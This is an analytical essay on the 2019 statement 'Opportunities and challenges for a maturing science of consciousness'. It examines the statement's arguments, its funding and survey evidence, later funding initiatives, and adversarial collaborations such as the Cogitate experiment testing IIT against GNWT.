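# "Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness": the 2019 statement by Matthias Michel and 57 co-authors

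## Who wrote the 2019 statement and what it argues

In *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness*, Michel, Beck and colleagues (2019) argued that the scientific study of consciousness had matured enough to deserve steadier funding, more jobs and more careful publicity. The paper is a four-page comment in *Nature Human Behaviour* with 58 authors, and it reports no new experiment. Most of it makes the field's case to outsiders, especially funders. A few paragraphs warn researchers in the field about their own habits, and these warnings are relevant to disputes that broke out in the following years.

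### What consciousness science studies

Consciousness here means subjective experience. Seth, He and Hohwy (2015), in the editorial that launched the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, gave the usual definition that a creature is conscious when there is "something it is like" to be that creature. They also described consciousness more plainly as what goes away in dreamless sleep and comes back in the morning.

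Researchers separate states of consciousness from its contents. States are overall conditions such as being awake, asleep, anaesthetised or in a coma. Contents are what an awake person experiences at a given moment, such as seeing a face. Knowing how an anaesthetised brain differs from a waking one does not explain why a waking person sees one briefly flashed word and misses the next. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* that work on states matters in the clinic but does not directly address how the brain produces the feel of an experience.

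Scientists can measure brain activity and behaviour but cannot measure experience directly, so they rely on what people report. In a typical experiment, a picture appears for a fraction of a second, followed by a second image (a "mask") that often keeps the viewer from seeing the first. The viewer then says whether the picture was visible, and the experimenter compares brain activity on trials where people saw it with activity on trials where they did not. Behaviour alone would mislead, because some patients with damage to the visual cortex show bodily reactions to a threatening image while insisting that they see nothing. For much of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists treated reports of experience as unfit for science. The study of consciousness recovered only in the 1990s, when researchers could use brain imaging to compare those reports with brain activity.

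Four theories dominate the arguments. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that information becomes conscious when a network including frontal and parietal cortex broadcasts it across the brain. Information stays in local circuits and remains unconscious until it crosses a threshold, a step the review *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) describes as "ignition". Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. In an example from *The Current of Consciousness* (2023), visual cortex registers a painting's areas of red and green, but the viewer does not experience seeing a painting until prefrontal areas represent that seeing.

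Local recurrence theory holds that visual experience arises when higher visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, without needing a broadcast. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth, Wilke and colleagues, 2013) traces that idea to Gerald Edelman and Victor Lamme. Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from the character of experience rather than from the brain. It holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a causally unified whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much the system's causal structure exceeds that of its separate parts. Because this definition does not refer to neurons, IIT has implications for things other than brains.

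### The 58 names

Matthias Michel, then in the philosophy department at Sorbonne Université, wrote most of the statement with Hakwan Lau of UCLA and Stephen Fleming of University College London. According to the accepted manuscript, the other co-authors sent several rounds of comments and jointly approved the final version. The signatories describe themselves as philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists, physicians and computer scientists. Their departments include neurology and anaesthesiology, and one signatory, Kayuet Liu, is in sociology.

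Leading supporters of three of the four theories signed. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed GNWT, David Rosenthal and Lau are prominent defenders of higher-order theories, and Lamme is the main advocate of local recurrence. Giulio Tononi, who devised IIT, and Christof Koch, its best-known supporter, did not sign. Koch's absence is a little surprising because he signed a 2014 letter in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* defending the field's progress, and all seven of his co-signatories signed the 2019 statement. The published text gives no reason for his absence, which doesn't necessarily mean he refused. Tononi's and Koch's absence matters for the discussion of untestable claims, because the only example there is close to something IIT implies. Michel and colleagues write that their views "should not be mistaken for a complete consensus within the field".

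### From better methods to better medicine

In the early 1990s the field gained its first academic society, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, along with dedicated conferences and journals. Michel and colleagues begin by arguing that its methodological standards have risen quickly since then, in line with the rest of neuroscience. They attribute much of this to controlled experiments that use subjective reports. These experiments opened up the study of metacognition (people's knowledge of their own mental processes) and mind-wandering, and helped move debate from "speculations based on personal authority" towards predictions that experiments can test.

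They offer little support for this. For the rise in rigour they cite the 2014 letter, and for the turn to testable predictions they cite a 2011 article in which Lau and Rosenthal defend higher-order theories. Eight of the ten works in the reference list have at least one signatory as an author. Such overlap is hard to avoid when much of a small field signs one statement, but it means a sceptical funder is getting the signatories' own testimony rather than an independent assessment.

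Michel and his co-authors then turn to medicine, asking that consciousness science be recognised as "an indispensable area of biomedical research". The strongest example concerns patients who cannot respond. In 2006 Adrian Owen, one of the signatories, and his colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain scans resembled those of healthy volunteers doing the same. The statement mentions machines once, in a list of cases where detecting consciousness matters, along with anaesthetised patients, infants and other animals.

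Michel and colleagues see the most unused potential in psychiatry. They complain that the US National Institute of Mental Health leaves consciousness out of the strategic areas in its Research Domain Criteria, its framework for organising research on mental disorders, although how patients feel matters as much in treatment as their physiological symptoms. Pain researchers, they note, have already shifted their focus from how the body registers harmful stimulation to what shapes the pain a person feels. In schizophrenia, explicit and implicit processing seem to be impaired to different degrees, a difference that research comparing conscious with unconscious processing could investigate. The statement's longer discussion of anxiety best illustrates what it calls a "virtuous cycle", in which theory guides treatment and the results of treatment help refine the theory.

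### Anxiety and the virtuous cycle

The dispute is about the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to threats. Many researchers have treated it as the centre of a single fear circuit that produces the racing heart, the urge to flee and the feeling of fear. If they are right, a treatment that reduces activity in the amygdala should make the patient feel less afraid.

In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, a source for the 2019 statement, LeDoux and Pine (2016) argue that there are two systems. Largely subcortical circuits, including the amygdala, drive defensive behaviour and bodily arousal, mostly unconsciously, while cortical circuits generate feelings of fear and anxiety. They point out that people with amygdala damage can still feel fear and panic, and that threatening images shown too briefly to notice activate the amygdala without making the viewer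 afraid.

Their account would explain a good deal of the disappointment in drug development. Rats and mice avoid brightly lit open areas, and a compound that makes them stay there longer becomes a candidate for treating human anxiety. But if feelings depend on different circuits from defensive behaviour, such a compound may make a rat bolder without reducing a patient's fear. LeDoux and Pine cite drugs that block receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which takes part in the stress response. Over some 20 years, these drugs reliably reduced defensive behaviour in rodents but did very little for patients.

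A technique that Lau helped to develop comes close to testing the idea in people. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, recruited 17 volunteers with a strong but subclinical fear of at least two animals. They used scans from other people to train a program to recognise the brain activity of someone seeing a spider, for example. Each volunteer then lay in a scanner and tried, by any mental strategy, to make a disc on a screen grow. The disc grew, and the volunteer earned more money, when activity in visual areas resembled the spider pattern, but the volunteers were not told this. After five days, the amygdala and the skin responded less to pictures of the target animal, while responses to the other feared animal stayed much the same. The volunteers could not tell which animal had been the target.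 The researchers acknowledged that the procedure might change only bodily reactions and not felt fear.

Six years later Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, tested the method on people with diagnosed phobias. The amygdala response to the target animal fell more than the response to the control animal, and self-reported fear did not change significantly. The two-system view predicts this split, but the result is weaker support than it looks. The team planned for 30 participants but could analyse only 18 because the pandemic cut recruitment short. The fear ratings came from 17 people looking at photographs, which may not be very frightening. The team also predicted that felt fear would stay the same, and a small sample tends to show no significant change whether or not there is one.

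Fanselow and Pennington (2017) raised a serious objection to the whole framework in *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear*. They replied that felt fear and bodily responses rise and fall together as people learn and unlearn a fear, and that amygdala damage reduces both. They saw no evidence that anyone feels fear without the bodily response. They also worried that if bodily responses reveal nothing about feelings, psychiatry would lose most of what it has learned from animal research and fall back on self-report, which researchers had moved away from because it was unreliable.

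Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, answer by citing patients who report intense fear while their heart rate and skin responses are normal or low. They put the overlap between self-report and the other measures at 27–28% of the variance on the most optimistic estimates. That figure does not settle much, because a loose correlation would be expected whether feeling and bodily response come from separate systems or from one system that self-report measures badly. It would help to show that the mismatches are systematic, for instance that they occur with particular drugs or in particular kinds of patient. Beta-blockers provide some initial evidence, since they can steady the heart and the hands without necessarily relieving anxiety.

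So theory has already given clinicians a reason to measure feelings separately. It seems less certain that clinical results will help theorists in return. If treatments calmed the amygdala but left felt fear unchanged, that would be evidence against the amygdala as the source of the feeling. But LeDoux and Pine describe both the global workspace and higher-order theories as giving prefrontal cortex a leading part in experience. Either theory could accommodate the result, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

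### Money, and five pieces of advice

Michel and colleagues blame the field's small size on a shortage of grants and posts, which they document with counts of European and US grants and a 2018 survey of researchers. A sentence acknowledging the survey's "inevitable sampling biases" appears in the accepted manuscript but not in the published version. Newer specialities such as neuroeconomics and social neuroscience have created many more jobs, and the authors suspect that universities avoid hiring in an area that looks unfundable. In the United States, work on states of consciousness attracts public money. Researchers who study the contents of consciousness find it harder to get, partly because of a common belief that research on attention, memory and perception already covers their topic.

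Private money could fill the gap. Michel and colleagues name companies such as Neuralink and Facebook, and foundations including the Templeton Foundation, whose sister charity, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, later funded experiments testing rival theories against each other. They warn that such donors may fund overambitious projects or choose recipients through personal contacts instead of proper review. They also give advice on handling these risks and publicity.

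1. Avoid overemphasis on "projects of unrealistic ambition", such as an attempt to pin down a complete, universal theory of consciousness beyond what anyone can test now or in the near future.
2. Distinguish empirically productive hypotheses from untestable claims.
3. Evaluate theories partly by their clinical applications.
4. Secure open and fair peer review for privately funded research, by experts who have no conflicts of interest and broadly represent the state of the art.
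5. Communicate real breakthroughs adequately to other disciplines and the public, and identify myths and speculation as such.

A single laboratory could immediately act on the advice about ambition, testability and clinical use, which is methodological. The advice about peer review and publicity is institutional, so foundations, universities and journalists would have to change what they do.

The statement gives almost no guidance on how to carry any of this out. It offers no criterion of testability. Its only example is the claim that an inactive set of logic gates could be conscious, which it attributes to panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of matter). It does not name IIT. It immediately grants that such projects may have intellectual merit and that ideas that sound far-fetched sometimes turn out to be plausible. Its reason for holding back on them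 is that money is scarce, so this is a rule about priorities more than a judgment about what counts as science.

Clinical usefulness is also an awkward way to judge a theory. A measure can work in the clinic even if the theory that inspired it is wrong, and a true theory may have no medical use for decades. Clinical usefulness can also conflict with the demand for testability. *Illuminating consciousness* lists some of IIT's claims as contested for being unfalsifiable, but the same entry reports that measures of integrated information track the passage from coma to wakefulness. A funder who applied both criteria would not know whether to support work on IIT.

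Michel and his co-authors want reviewers who have no conflicts of interest but are "genuinely invested" in the subject. Such reviewers are hard to find in a field they admit is small, because people invested in it have usually backed a theory or trained with someone who did. They do not discuss whether a supporter of GNWT has a conflict when judging a proposal to develop IIT, or specify who would find the reviewers or label the speculation. Four pages may be too few to set out procedures, but the signatories were the people best placed to supply them.

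### A harsher account by two of the same writers

In the same year, two of the statement's three main writers, Lau and Michel (2019), described the field much less favorably in *A socio-historical take on the meta-problem of consciousness*. They were replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked why people think consciousness is so hard to explain. Part of their answer is that existing explanations have been poor because the field "has not been particularly successful at getting the basic facts right". They add that electricity would also seem mysterious to anyone who tried to explain it from Thales's doctrine that everything is water.

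Lau and Michel blame a vicious cycle. While consciousness was a taboo subject, only scientists with secure reputations could safely work on it, and many of them were near the end of their careers and wanted one last great discovery. Lau and Michel call these figures "gurus", a word they borrow. Their example is John Eccles, who won a Nobel Prize for careful work on nerve cells and later proposed that the mind acts on the brain like a quantum probability field. Admirers from other disciplines support a guru and gain standing in return. Peer review weakens, the press promotes the boldest ideas, public funders stay away, and researchers turn to private donors, who rely more on personal connections. The quality of the work suffers, and the subject keeps its bad reputation. Lau and Michel would prefer an "incremental" approach that answers small questions one at a time, much as biologists dispelled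 the mystery of life by working out heredity and homeostasis.

The two views are compatible. Standards can rise quickly from a low base and still fall short, and a text meant to persuade funders will emphasize the rise. Lau and Michel also say that many researchers already do incremental work and that their historical examples do not describe the whole field. Read alongside their paper, though, the statement's advice on ambition, peer review and publicity looks like an attempt to break the cycle, worded so that all 58 signatories could accept it.

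The two texts differ on private money. Lau and Michel write that it is generally considered less preferable for the field's long-term health, and cite the 2019 statement for this. The statement warns about personal contacts, but it also speaks of "crucial opportunities" and calls the contributions of public and private funders "unique and irreplaceable". Lau and Michel cite it again at the end, saying that 58 current researchers support some of the observations behind their model. The other signatories approved the warnings about review and the media, but they did not sign anything about gurus or about a field that gets its basic facts wrong. Since Lau and Michel largely wrote the statement themselves, it gives their model little independent support.

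## Counts of grants and surveys of researchers

In the 2019 statement, Michel and colleagues support their complaint about funding with two grant counts and a survey. They report that between 2007 and 2017, 0.25% of all grants from the European Research Council (ERC) went to projects focused on consciousness. The share at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was one-tenth of that, or about 0.025%.

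### What the grant counts can show

The tenfold gap is a difference in shares, and the NIH's yearly budget is more than ten times the ERC's, so the NIH could have funded just as many projects on consciousness. The counts show that consciousness made up a smaller part of what the NIH funds, which depends on what else it funds. We therefore can't conclude from them that Americans received less public money than Europeans for work on consciousness.

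The ERC supports nearly every academic discipline, whereas the NIH funds biomedical research, and this difference biases the comparison in two directions. The European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2019 List of Principal Investigators* (2020) includes projects on RNA silencing and on formal methods for stochastic models, and the Council's separate list for the social sciences and humanities has one on fertility and the labour market. Grants in fields like these raise the ERC's total but do not go to consciousness research, so the share among European neuroscience grants is probably well above 0.25%, and the real gap with the NIH may be wider than tenfold. The bias in the other direction arises because the ERC can also fund philosophers of mind, whose American counterparts would apply to an agency outside the comparison. The count also omits the US National Science Foundation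 (NSF) and Europe's national funding agencies.

The statement gives no raw numbers and leaves the criteria for which projects counted as focused on consciousness to supplementary notes. Because the fractions are so small, including or excluding research on sleep and anaesthesia could change the NIH share severalfold. Michel and his co-authors count several R01s, the NIH's standard grant for a substantial research project, among the awards for work on states of consciousness. They cite one supplementary note for both the one-tenth figure and the difficulties of research on the contents of consciousness, and a different note for the R01s on states. If the one-tenth figure also covers research on states, researchers who study contents are worse off than it suggests.

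A count based on titles or summaries would also miss consciousness research described in other terms. A scientist who thinks reviewers are wary of the word "consciousness" can propose a study of visual perception instead. Biyu He, a signatory who studies conscious perception, acknowledges an R01 grant with a National Eye Institute code. Some of the apparent shortage of funding may therefore reflect how grants are labeled, though researchers who have to disguise their topic still have reason to complain.

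The claim that newer specialities have created many more jobs is weaker. Michel and colleagues again put the evidence in a supplementary note, and they only "suspect" that poor funding is the cause. The same pattern could also arise because universities hire consciousness researchers under broader headings such as cognitive neuroscience, or because few candidates present themselves as consciousness specialists when they expect no such posts.

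### The 2018 survey

The statement relies on *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) for evidence of opinion in the field. Nine of the survey's ten authors also signed the statement. Michel and colleagues advertised the 23-question survey on Facebook, Twitter and other social media for about two weeks in early 2018, and 249 people answered. Of these, 80% worked in academia, 54% were based in Europe and 31% in North America. The survey classed 106 respondents as experts because they had published more than five papers on consciousness or had attended the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC). Even a student who had been to one meeting would qualify, but Michel and colleagues say that the results did not vary much with the definition.

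Most respondents (78%) thought the field was making progress. Thirty-six percent thought funding was harder to get for consciousness research than for other areas of neuroscience they knew, a view more common in North America than in Europe. About half thought academic jobs were harder to find. Many respondents took neither side on the remaining questions, which involved comparisons.

| View | Agreed | Took the opposite view |
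|---|---|---|
| Consciousness research is less rigorous than other neuroscience | 34% | 8% |
| Popular media cover it less accurately than other science | 44% | 5% |
| Public funding is preferable to private funding | 47% | 6% |
| It is more rigorous than social neuroscience | 33% | 10% |
| Funding is harder to get than in social neuroscience | 31% | 6% |
| The job market is harder than in social neuroscience | 41% | 3% |

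People who answer an unpaid survey about consciousness science probably care about it more than most scientists do. The survey paper acknowledges this but replies that respondents were critical of the field, since more of them rated it below its neighbours on rigour than above. This is a fair but limited reply. The paper also argues that a bias common to the whole sample would cancel out when comparing experts with non-experts. But the experts may have taken part because they knew the researchers running the survey, and the non-experts because they had read about consciousness in the press. Their biases would then differ and would not cancel out.

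In the accepted manuscript of the 2019 statement, Michel and colleagues conceded sampling bias in the survey but called its results plausible, partly because they "align with the experiences of the present group of authors". This is weak support, because nearly everyone who ran the survey belongs to that group. The published version omits both the concession and the defence, and describes the survey only as "informal".

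Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more recent survey in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, which gives some idea of opinion outside the field. They emailed some 280,000 people who had published in neuroscience journals and analysed 2,657 replies. Of these, 82% agreed that the relation between mental and neural activity is, or should be, a concern for neuroscience, and 66% called it relevant to their own research. These results suggest that neuroscientists don't regard the subject as taboo. But only 1.39% of those who received the invitation responded, and people who find such questions pointless would have been the least likely to reply. Researchers can also care about the mind–brain problem without supporting funding for the people who work on it.

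### Does a reputation for weak methods explain the shortage?

Michel and colleagues use the survey to argue that funders neglect consciousness research for some reason other than sloppiness, which would give researchers a grievance. Respondents tended to rate consciousness research as more rigorous than social neuroscience, which studies the brain processes behind social behaviour, yet they thought it had less funding and fewer jobs available. The researchers who ran the survey conclude that the perceived lack of rigour "does not explain the lack of funding and jobs".

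The comparison with social neuroscience shows that perceived rigour cannot be the only thing that affects funding, but it could still play a part. Social neuroscience may have advantages that make up for a weaker reputation, such as obvious relevance to autism or a subject that reviewers find easy to understand. Compared with neuroscience as a whole, consciousness research is seen as both less rigorous and harder to fund, as the rejected explanation predicts.

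The survey's respondents were also the wrong people for this purpose. Grants and posts depend on how review panels and hiring committees judge the field, and most of their members work in other fields. Even if every respondent rated consciousness research above social neuroscience, the panels might do the opposite. And since the survey measured how difficult people believed funding was to get, it compared one set of impressions with another. Comparing success rates for similar proposals in the two fields would test the argument properly.

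### Which theories researchers favour

Respondents also chose the theory they found most promising, and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) came first with 28%. Among the 143 non-experts, integrated information theory (IIT) led with 22%, or about 31 people. The abstract wrongly describes this group as "most" non-expert researchers. The survey report suggests that heavy promotion in the popular media may explain IIT's appeal to non-experts, and that its mathematics may also impress them. Both suggestions fit the statement's concerns about publicity, but the survey did not test them.

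The answers depended partly on the options. Respondents could choose GNWT, higher-order theories, local recurrence theory or IIT, and everything else fell under "other". *Consciousness*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, described the absence of panpsychism as the most surprising omission. The researchers who ran the survey thought it unlikely that leaving out other theories had favoured any of the four. But IIT is the nearest of the four to panpsychism, so it could have attracted panpsychism's sympathisers, who had no closer option.

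Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) used a better-defined sample in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*. Two of the team, Anil Seth and Simon van Gaal, had signed the 2019 statement. They surveyed people at the ASSC meetings of 2018 and 2019 and received 307 responses, of which 166 remained after they removed repeat entries and people who had attended neither meeting or did not study consciousness. These 166 respondents made up roughly 37% of those at the first meeting and 16% of those at the second. Graduate students were 39% of the respondents. The questions covered theories and definitions, not funding.

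Francken and her colleagues counted 75% agreement as consensus, and the answers to several basic questions fell short of that. About 61% thought that people experience more than they can access for thought and report, and 35% thought that consciousness requires higher-order states. A third believed in a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious processing. Supporters of GNWT also tended to support higher-order theories. This was the strongest link between any two of the ten theories in the survey. The overlap affects how to read the 2018 result, because a question about the single most promising theory would split the votes of people who like both.

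The later survey, conducted among people at the field's main meeting, let respondents rate each theory separately, and 43% found IIT promising. GNWT and higher-order theories did better, but the result shows that IIT's appeal is not limited to outsiders.

In September 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter calling IIT "pseudoscience", according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) polled people at a New York University conference and the ASSC's annual meeting, both in 2025. Of the 247 respondents, 153 were from the ASSC. The survey included a question about theories, and the table compares the ASSC groups. Predictive processing, which heads the first column, holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and that these predictions shape experience.

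| Theory | Francken and colleagues, 2018–19 | Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | 58% | 32% |
| GNWT | 55% | 46% |
| Higher-order theories | 51% | 23% |
| IIT | 43% | 26% |
| Local recurrence theory | 35% | 19% |
| Quantum theories | 9% | 10% |

Support for IIT fell from 43% to 26% between the two surveys, but the table gives little reason to credit the letter with this. Almost every theory lost support, probably because the format changed. The earlier respondents rated each theory on a five-point scale, whereas the later ones ticked as many boxes as they liked from a list of sixteen options. IIT kept about 60% of its earlier figure, a larger share than predictive processing, local recurrence or higher-order theories kept. Among the theories with wide support, only GNWT clearly kept more. If the letter had turned many researchers against IIT, support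 for it should have fallen further than support for its rivals.

The gap between experts and non-experts does not reappear in 2025 either. Of the 177 respondents who had written about consciousness, 27% chose IIT, compared with 16 of the other 70, or 23%. Everyone in this sample had some connection with a specialist conference, so IIT may still be more popular with the wider public. But the 2025 result does mean that the 2018 finding, which rests on about thirty people, needs repeating before anyone bases a theory of media influence on it.

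### A second look at American funding

The 2019 statement had some practical effect on funding. In October 2021 Brian Odegaard of the University of Florida and Megan Peters, a signatory, invited applications to a project meant to help American consciousness researchers win federal grants. *The "Fund Consciousness Science!" project* (Odegaard 2021) cites the statement to support its description of US funding as "challenging".

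*Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities* (Bradford, Shen and colleagues, 2024), their report on the project, gives new figures from ConTraSt, a database of experiments that bear on theories of consciousness. About 32% of the studies include an American site and about 75% a European one, but only about 10% come from American sites alone. US-only projects with government funding make up just over 7% of the studies, and the corresponding figure for Europe is over 34%.

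The sentence then defines the 7% as the probability that a US-only study had government funding. This differs from the share of all studies that are both US-only and government-funded, and the two cannot both be 7%. US-only studies make up 10% of the database. If 7% of all studies are US-only and government-funded, then the government funded around 70% of the US-only studies. If 7% of the US-only studies had government funding, then those government-funded studies make up less than 1% of the database.

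Whether there is a disparity to explain depends on which reading is correct. Under the first, US-only teams produce few of these studies but usually have public money when they do. The European rate would be at least 45%, because Europe-only studies cannot exceed the 75% that include a European site, and it might be no higher than the American rate. Only the second reading supports the claim of "significant disparities in the rates" of public funding. The words "due to the relatively few U.S.-only sites" fit the first reading better, since a scarcity of US-only studies would lower their share of the database but not their rate of funding. Bradford and colleagues have put their annotated copy of the database online, so anyone can recount the studies to settle the question. A recount would still miss experiments that never took place for lack of money, and about 26% of the listed studies give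 no clear funding information.

The project was small. In March 2022, 20 early-career researchers met in Washington with seven scientists who had won federal grants and four programme officers, who manage grant schemes at the NIH, the NSF and two military research offices. The early-career researchers pitched projects in groups and later competed for money to collect pilot data. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Aligning Consciousness Research with US Funding Mechanisms* lists a $234,000 grant for the work and a plan for five awards. The organisers eventually made eight awards totalling about $150,000, a little under $19,000 each. The 2019 statement had not suggested using private money to help researchers get public funding.

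Bradford and colleagues blame much of the funding problem on vocabulary, since reviewers may take "consciousness" to mean wakefulness, sentience or something else. They advise applicants to define their terms, drop words such as "qualia" and write "conscious perception" or "perceptual awareness". This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a grant, but it could also reinforce a misconception that Michel and his co-authors complained of in 2019, that research on attention, memory and perception already covers consciousness.

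It is not known whether the advice works. According to the Templeton page, the project would compare the grant success of attendees with that of similar researchers who did not attend. The 2024 report mentions positive feedback and later tutorials at ASSC meetings, but no such comparison.

### From a workshop to an NIH network

In June 2023 the NIH and the NSF supported a three-day workshop on consciousness at the NIH. Biyu He, who held the NSF conference grant for the meeting, reported on it in *Next frontiers in consciousness research* (2023). Speakers covered anaesthesia and brain injury as well as conscious vision, memory, emotion and the will, so the contents of consciousness got at least as much attention as its states. The participants agreed that the field should use a range of methods, develop experiments that work in both humans and other animals, and look for general principles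 in a "theory-neutral" way. They also accepted that different kinds of experience might not share one mechanism. This is close to the 2019 statement's advice against pursuing a complete, universal theory, although Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi each presented one of their own.

He wrote that the core field had "soundly coalesced" on defining consciousness as subjective awareness. However, *NIH Blueprint for Neuroscience* (2026), a proposal from the National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health that draws on the same workshop, describes current approaches as somewhat fragmented, partly because researchers use different operational definitions. Both accounts can be right, because researchers may agree that they are studying subjective awareness but disagree about which measurement reveals it. The answers that Francken and her colleagues collected suggest that many researchers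 do disagree about this.

The centre's advisory council approved the proposal on 17 April 2026. It would create a research network, backed by 14 NIH institutes, centres and offices, to agree on definitions, compare measures of consciousness, address ethical questions and train researchers across disciplines. The proposal cites He's report but not the 2019 statement. Later that month the NIH published a forecast of the funding call, *Establishing a Research Network to Guide Foundational Research on Human Consciousness* (2026), which lists one expected award of $600,000. For comparison, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness* describes a $20 million commitment to experiments that test competing theories against each other.

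According to the forecast, the NIH will fund a network to strengthen and integrate the field "rather than support discrete, hypothesis-driven projects". The money will therefore not pay for experiments, which are what most researchers need a grant for. The clinical case for the network mainly concerns states of consciousness, with prominent examples including coma, delirium, seizures and sleep disorders, although the April proposal also mentions hallucinations and aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. The network might supply better measures to a researcher studying why one flashed word reaches awareness and the next does not, but the study would need another funder. In late November 2026 the call was still a forecast, with publication planned for 1 December, applications due in February 2027 and work starting that September.

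## Experiments that set theories against each other

In the 2019 statement, Michel and his co-authors asked researchers to put testable hypotheses first. The field already had hundreds of relevant experiments by then, yet researchers still took more than 20 theories seriously in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*. Itay Yaron and Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University, with Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts, offered a partial explanation in 2022. Their ConTraSt database, which Bradford and colleagues later used for their funding figures, covered 412 experiments whose authors related their findings to at least one of the four main theories. A computer program given only an experiment's methods could predict with 80% accuracy which theory the experiment supported (Medical Xpress, 2022).

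The 80% accuracy is less damning than it sounds, because a program given only the frequency of each outcome would have scored about 68%. The most informative choice of method was whether to study states of consciousness or its contents. The camps had largely been studying different things, since 79% of the experiments supporting IIT were on states and 73% of those supporting GNWT were on contents. Among experiments on states alone, methods predicted the supported theory no better than chance. Among those on contents, the recording technique helped only slightly (63% accuracy against 57% by chance).

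About a third of the experiments set out to test a theory's predictions, and 7% tested predictions from more than one theory. Only 15% challenged a theory.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design a study together and fix their predictions before anyone collects the data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a way to resolve scientific conflicts in general. Dawid Potgieter designed a programme of such studies on consciousness for the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) in 2018 and managed it until July 2022.

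Potgieter (2021) contrasted the programme with ordinary grant-making, in which each camp wins its own grant, publishes its own results and criticises the other side afterwards. TWCF starts with a workshop where supporters of the theories and some uncommitted researchers look for an experiment on which the theories make incompatible predictions. This is hard because, as Melloni recalled in a news feature reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology, each theorist proposed experiments whose results they already expected. If the group finds a suitable experiment, it applies for a grant and publicly registers the predictions and the results that would count as passing or failing. Laboratories with no stake in either theory then collect and analyse the data. The group publishes all the findings together, and each side adds its own interpretation.

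Potgieter also said that the method suits only some kinds of research, requires a large commitment and can only falsify hypotheses.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) committed $20 million to five projects in 2019, according to the same news feature. The foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* puts the whole initiative, including smaller grants, at $30 million. TWCF held six workshops and funded projects from five of them. The sixth, on IIT and a quantum theory of consciousness, did not produce a suitable experiment. The first workshop took place in March 2018, eleven months before the 2019 statement appeared, so the statement cannot have prompted the programme.

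### The Cogitate experiment

The first workshop led to a $5 million project comparing IIT with GNWT, run by the Cogitate Consortium. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the project's first experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Three of the 2019 signatories took part: Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT, Melloni led the project with Mudrik and Pitts, and Hal Blumenfeld led the brain-imaging work at Yale. Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT.

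The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown from the front, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two particular targets, such as one face and one object. This made half the pictures in each block irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate brain activity linked to seeing a picture from activity linked to acting on it.

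The consortium used three recording methods because each has different strengths. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, 120 people) tracks blood flow and locates activity well but slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG, 102 people) measures the brain's magnetic fields, with precise timing but less certain location. Electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients gave precise timing and location, but only where doctors had placed them. The team used a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data to settle its methods and kept the rest for the final test. The final analyses included 73 people for fMRI, 65 for MEG and up to 31 of the epilepsy patients.

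| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Mainly in posterior cortex, with nothing added by prefrontal cortex | In prefrontal cortex too |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst in prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it vanishes |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas with areas specialised for faces or objects, throughout | Prefrontal cortex with the specialised areas, briefly |

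To find out where the brain represents content, the team trained programs to tell from brain activity what someone was looking at. The programs distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time with electrodes in posterior cortex and about 70% of the time with prefrontal electrodes, against 50% for guessing. Both results were compatible with both theories, but the results for the direction a face was pointing were harder to reconcile with GNWT. The programs identified direction about 95% of the time from posterior electrodes, but could not identify it from prefrontal electrodes or prefrontal fMRI signals. With prefrontal MEG they reached 35%, against 33% for guessing, and those signals may have come from further back in the brain. The registered rule required both category and orientation, so IIT passed, and GNWT passed only if that MEG result counts. Adding prefrontal signals to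 posterior ones did not improve accuracy in the electrode or MEG data. IIT predicted this, but so does GNWT, because on that theory prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding to it.

IIT also met the registered criteria on duration, but the evidence was weak. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces did so, and information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second. GNWT failed because none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted second burst when the picture vanished, although many responded when it appeared. Ten electrodes in visual areas showed this pattern, so the analysis could detect it. The MEG data supported neither theory on duration.

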